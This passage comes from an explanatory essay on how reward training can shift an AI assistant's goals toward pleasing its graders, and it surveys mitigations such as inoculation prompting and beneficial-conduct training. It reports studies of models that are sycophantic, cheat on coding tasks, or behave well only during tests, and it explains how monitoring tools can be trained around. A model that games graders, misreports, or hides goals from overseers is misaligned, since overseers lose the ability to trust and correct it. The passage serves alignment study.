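A commenter replies that models such as Claude Opus already reason well about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions they learned from human writing. Byrnes argues that such cases aren't truly unfamiliar, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. The commenter's reply seems strong for a health assistant, since doctors and ethicists have written at length about dying patients, but it is weaker for an AI powerful enough to create situations nobody has written about.

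Byrnes thinks that any useful version would have to block some updates and allow others. He suggests that human compassion works like this. People learn it from others who are physically present, and the brain mostly doesn't revise it when nobody is there, so most people don't gradually learn to betray absent friends, even when they would benefit. Similarly, the health company might let only cases with medical follow-up change its assistant's goal, and use star ratings only to improve the assistant's style. But a language model has no separate store of desires to protect. Byrnes acknowledges that the line between behavior and desires is fuzzy for such models, and he doesn't propose a solution.

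### Keeping the model ignorant of its grader

If the assistant had no concept of what its graders like, its choices couldn't come to depend on that concept. Developers could try to prevent it from learning the concept by removing texts about AI training from the pretraining data and never mentioning ratings in a prompt. This might keep the model from learning about the technical side of grading, such as reward models and test suites, but it would still learn the concept of approval, because it needs that concept to predict almost any conversation between people.

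Wentworth's plan relied on the model lacking only information about how developers had collected the labels. Byrnes objects that this helps only if the intended concept is simpler than similar concepts, and he doubts that it is.

The technical details of training are also getting harder to hide from models. Each new generation can read more about how companies trained earlier ones, and a model can infer a lot about its grader from what earns reward. Anthropic found signs of a grader in Claude Opus 4.8's activations, even though the prompts had never suggested one. Redwood Research expects future AIs to maintain much of the software that trains them, which would make it very hard to keep them ignorant of their own training.

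Redwood Research recommends nearly the opposite policy, in which developers describe the reward honestly, at least in a part of the prompt that the model has learned to trust. Developers could then redirect a model that follows its grader by describing a better grader. If they lied, a model that keeps learning after release would probably find out and stop believing them.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) also uses the model's knowledge. It adds labels that describe how an answer will be evaluated, so developers can train with weak feedback and later ask for the behavior that stronger oversight would reward. The evidence so far comes from two deliberately small experiments. The health company could label some training answers "rated by patients" and others "reviewed by doctors," then use the second label after release. Its assistant would probably give better advice, but it would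 also get a lot of practice at adapting its answers to whoever grades them.

### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* changes the instructions to match the flawed training signal instead of fixing the signal. During training, developers add a line to the prompt that asks for the bad behavior or says it is allowed. They leave that line out when people use the model.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the technique works by making the bad behavior less surprising. Normally, a model has to change in some general way before it will readily produce the bad answers in its training data. If the training prompt already asks for those answers, the model needs to change less, so less of the behavior remains when the prompt is removed.

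In one test, GPT-4.1 was trained on math answers, half in Spanish and half in French. It then answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. With "You always speak in Spanish" added to the Spanish half of the training data, the trained model reliably answered in French. Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training data also greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. The models still learned the narrow behaviors in the data, such as writing insecure code, perhaps because the line described only general malice.

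A separate paper with the same main title, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), includes a case closer to the health assistant. They trained a small model on math conversations in which the user was always right and the model agreed and praised the user. The model learned to agree with wrong answers too. When the training prompts included a statement that the user was correct, the model became less sycophantic, usually with a small loss of accuracy on that task. The exact wording mattered, and "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond."

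Wichers and colleagues also found a way to choose prompts. The more strongly a prompt brought out the bad behavior before training, the better it tended to prevent that behavior after training. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five tests. In the fifth, none of the prompts brought out the behavior, so the method couldn't rank them.

In both of these studies, the models imitated example answers. The evidence from reinforcement learning is more mixed. In *Shallow Beliefs*, a model with an inoculation prompt still learned to cheat on coding tasks, but on other tests it was about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. Giving the model the same permission beforehand, through synthetic documents, made it more misaligned. After learning to cheat, it had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat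 with neither the documents nor a prompt. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in the models they tested.

Inoculation can also leave a model with misalignment that certain prompts trigger. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt can bring it back, as can harmless prompts that call the model truthful. When GPT-4.1 was trained on answers it had written itself, the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers about 12% of the time, compared with 22% when another model had written the training answers, and similar-sounding prompts no longer had any effect. This is somewhat encouraging, because models also learn from their own answers in reinforcement learning. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tries to remove the trigger by training an inoculated model to answer the same way with the prompt as without it, but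 developers can do this only for triggers they know about.

None of these experiments tested whether the models' choices depended on anyone's welfare. The health company would also have to word its prompt carefully. If the prompt is "Tell patients what they want to hear", an assistant that reassures the man about sleeping pills is following instructions but acting against his welfare, so it might learn to set his welfare aside when asked. "No patient will read this, so write what a patient would most like to hear" may be a better prompt, because even a conscientious doctor could follow it.

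But the company's ratings come from real patients, so it can't use either prompt while the assistant is talking to them. It would have to collect the assistant's answers first and add the prompt only for the training update. Redwood Research expects this to be less effective.

### Training on beneficial conduct

Developers can also strengthen the intended concept directly, so that a model already uses it when training starts to reward the neighboring concept. The most extensive test of training for beneficial traits is OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. The researchers chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about possible harm. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 fields, such as health and law, along with criteria for grading the answers. The researchers then replaced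 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations. For comparison, they gave another model the same amount of training on the ordinary mixture alone.

One of their examples resembles the case of the man with the sleeping pills. A user is about to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, and asks only for calming movies. The comparison model recommends movies. The model with beneficial training warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and tells the user to first arrange a safe dose reduction with a doctor or pharmacist.

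The beneficial training improved results on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, by 9.1 percentage points on average. After correcting for multiple comparisons, 30 evaluations improved significantly and 3 got significantly worse. The gains also carried over to new fields. A model whose beneficial training conversations were all about health did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

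The improvement seems to come from what the researchers rewarded, since rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations produced no significant gains on any of ten representative evaluations. Refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, but more frequent refusals don't explain the improvement.

It is less clear how much of the improvement carries over to real use. The model improved on 14 of the 16 evaluations that used data from real traffic, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. Some of the larger gain on the other evaluations may come from the model recognizing that it was being tested, or those evaluations may have left more room for improvement.

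The study also doesn't show that the model's choices came to depend on people's welfare. Each beneficial conversation had a grader with written criteria, so a model that got better at guessing such criteria would also have earned more reward. A contrastive belief update could help distinguish a model whose choices depend on welfare from one that guesses the criteria.

One experiment tested whether good behavior survives later harmful training. A model with beneficial training and a comparison model both learned to give bad medical advice. Afterward, the first model had worsened by 0.08 on a general measure of misalignment, and the comparison model by 0.36. But the comparison model had not gone through any reinforcement learning, so the difference may come from reinforcement learning in general.

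Openly bad advice is also a different threat from ratings that conflict with welfare in 3% of cases. A more relevant experiment would give both models the same long training on star ratings and measure how long each keeps warning people about their pills. Redwood Research expects this kind of protection to weaken with more reinforcement learning, which can gradually remove traits that earn low reward. In the earlier toy model, making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start delays the switch about tenfold but doesn't prevent it. Character training also didn't stop gpt-oss-20b from learning to cheat at coding.

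### If the goal has partly moved

Because prevention may fail, Redwood Research also considers how to make a fitness-seeking model safer and more useful. It acknowledges that this analysis is speculative.

One proposal is to concentrate good grading near the end of training, especially for important work that is hard to check. A model that follows its grader should adapt to a new one quickly, because it mainly has to learn what now earns reward. This would improve its work without changing its goal.

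Another proposal is to *satiate* the model, which means giving it most of what it wants as long as it seems to be cooperating. In the earlier scoring formula, the health assistant gives weight *a* to the patient's expected benefit and weight *b* to the expected rating. Suppose the company convinces the assistant that it will get five stars for any answer that isn't obviously dangerous. The expected rating is then the same for all of these answers, so the assistant chooses between them based only on the patient's expected benefit, even if *b* is much larger than *a*. Satiation could therefore help if the assistant's goal has only partly moved. But if *a* has fallen to zero, the assistant no longer cares about patients and has no reason to prefer one of these answers to another. The assistant must also believe the promise, which is another reason for developers to be honest about rewards.

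Developers could give a model a mild form of reward-seeking before reinforcement learning begins, which Redwood Research calls a *spillway motivation*. If training then rewards some cheating, it may strengthen this relatively safe motive instead of a more dangerous one. Ideally, the motive would be stable and easy to satisfy, and the model would ignore rewards offered by anyone other than its developers. The drawbacks are that the model might cheat more often, or work less well once the motive is satisfied.

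Fitness-seekers may also be useful for monitoring each other. A copy that cares only about its own reward has no obvious reason to hide another copy's misconduct, unless it expects that copy to gain power and reward it for staying silent.

Redwood Research also warns that preventing fitness-seeking could encourage scheming. Inoculation, for example, is meant to let a model learn skills from flawed training without taking on the motives that the training rewards. But a model that can use its skills for any goal might be able to use them for a hidden goal.

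### Measuring without training on the measure

Since any of these methods could fail unnoticed, the company should test its assistant repeatedly during training, for example by running a contrastive belief update on a new checkpoint every week. If the advice began to follow ratings more closely, the company could return to an earlier checkpoint and change the training. OpenAI's researchers tracked many of their evaluations throughout the beneficial training, but those evaluations measured the model's behavior, not what that behavior depended on.

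Redwood Research warns that training against tools that read a model's thoughts can make the tools uninformative, even if the model isn't trying to fool them. If the assistant is rewarded for passing the test, training only has to change whatever the tool reads. Repeated correction can also favor better-hidden goals, because an assistant that openly pursues high star ratings gets corrected, while one that behaves well during tests because it wants to be released does not.

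Suppose 20% of training runs end in retargeting, and the test catches 90% of those without ever flagging a good run. If the company discards every run that fails and starts again, the share of passing runs that have retargeted is

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

Suppose the company instead trains each failing run until it passes. If this training changes only what the test detects, every run will pass, but 20% of the runs will still have retargeted.

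Discarding runs works less well when retargeting is the usual outcome. If 99% of runs retarget, about 91% of the runs that pass have also retargeted. The company would discard about eight runs on average before one passed, so a long series of failures is a good reason to distrust the run that finally passes.
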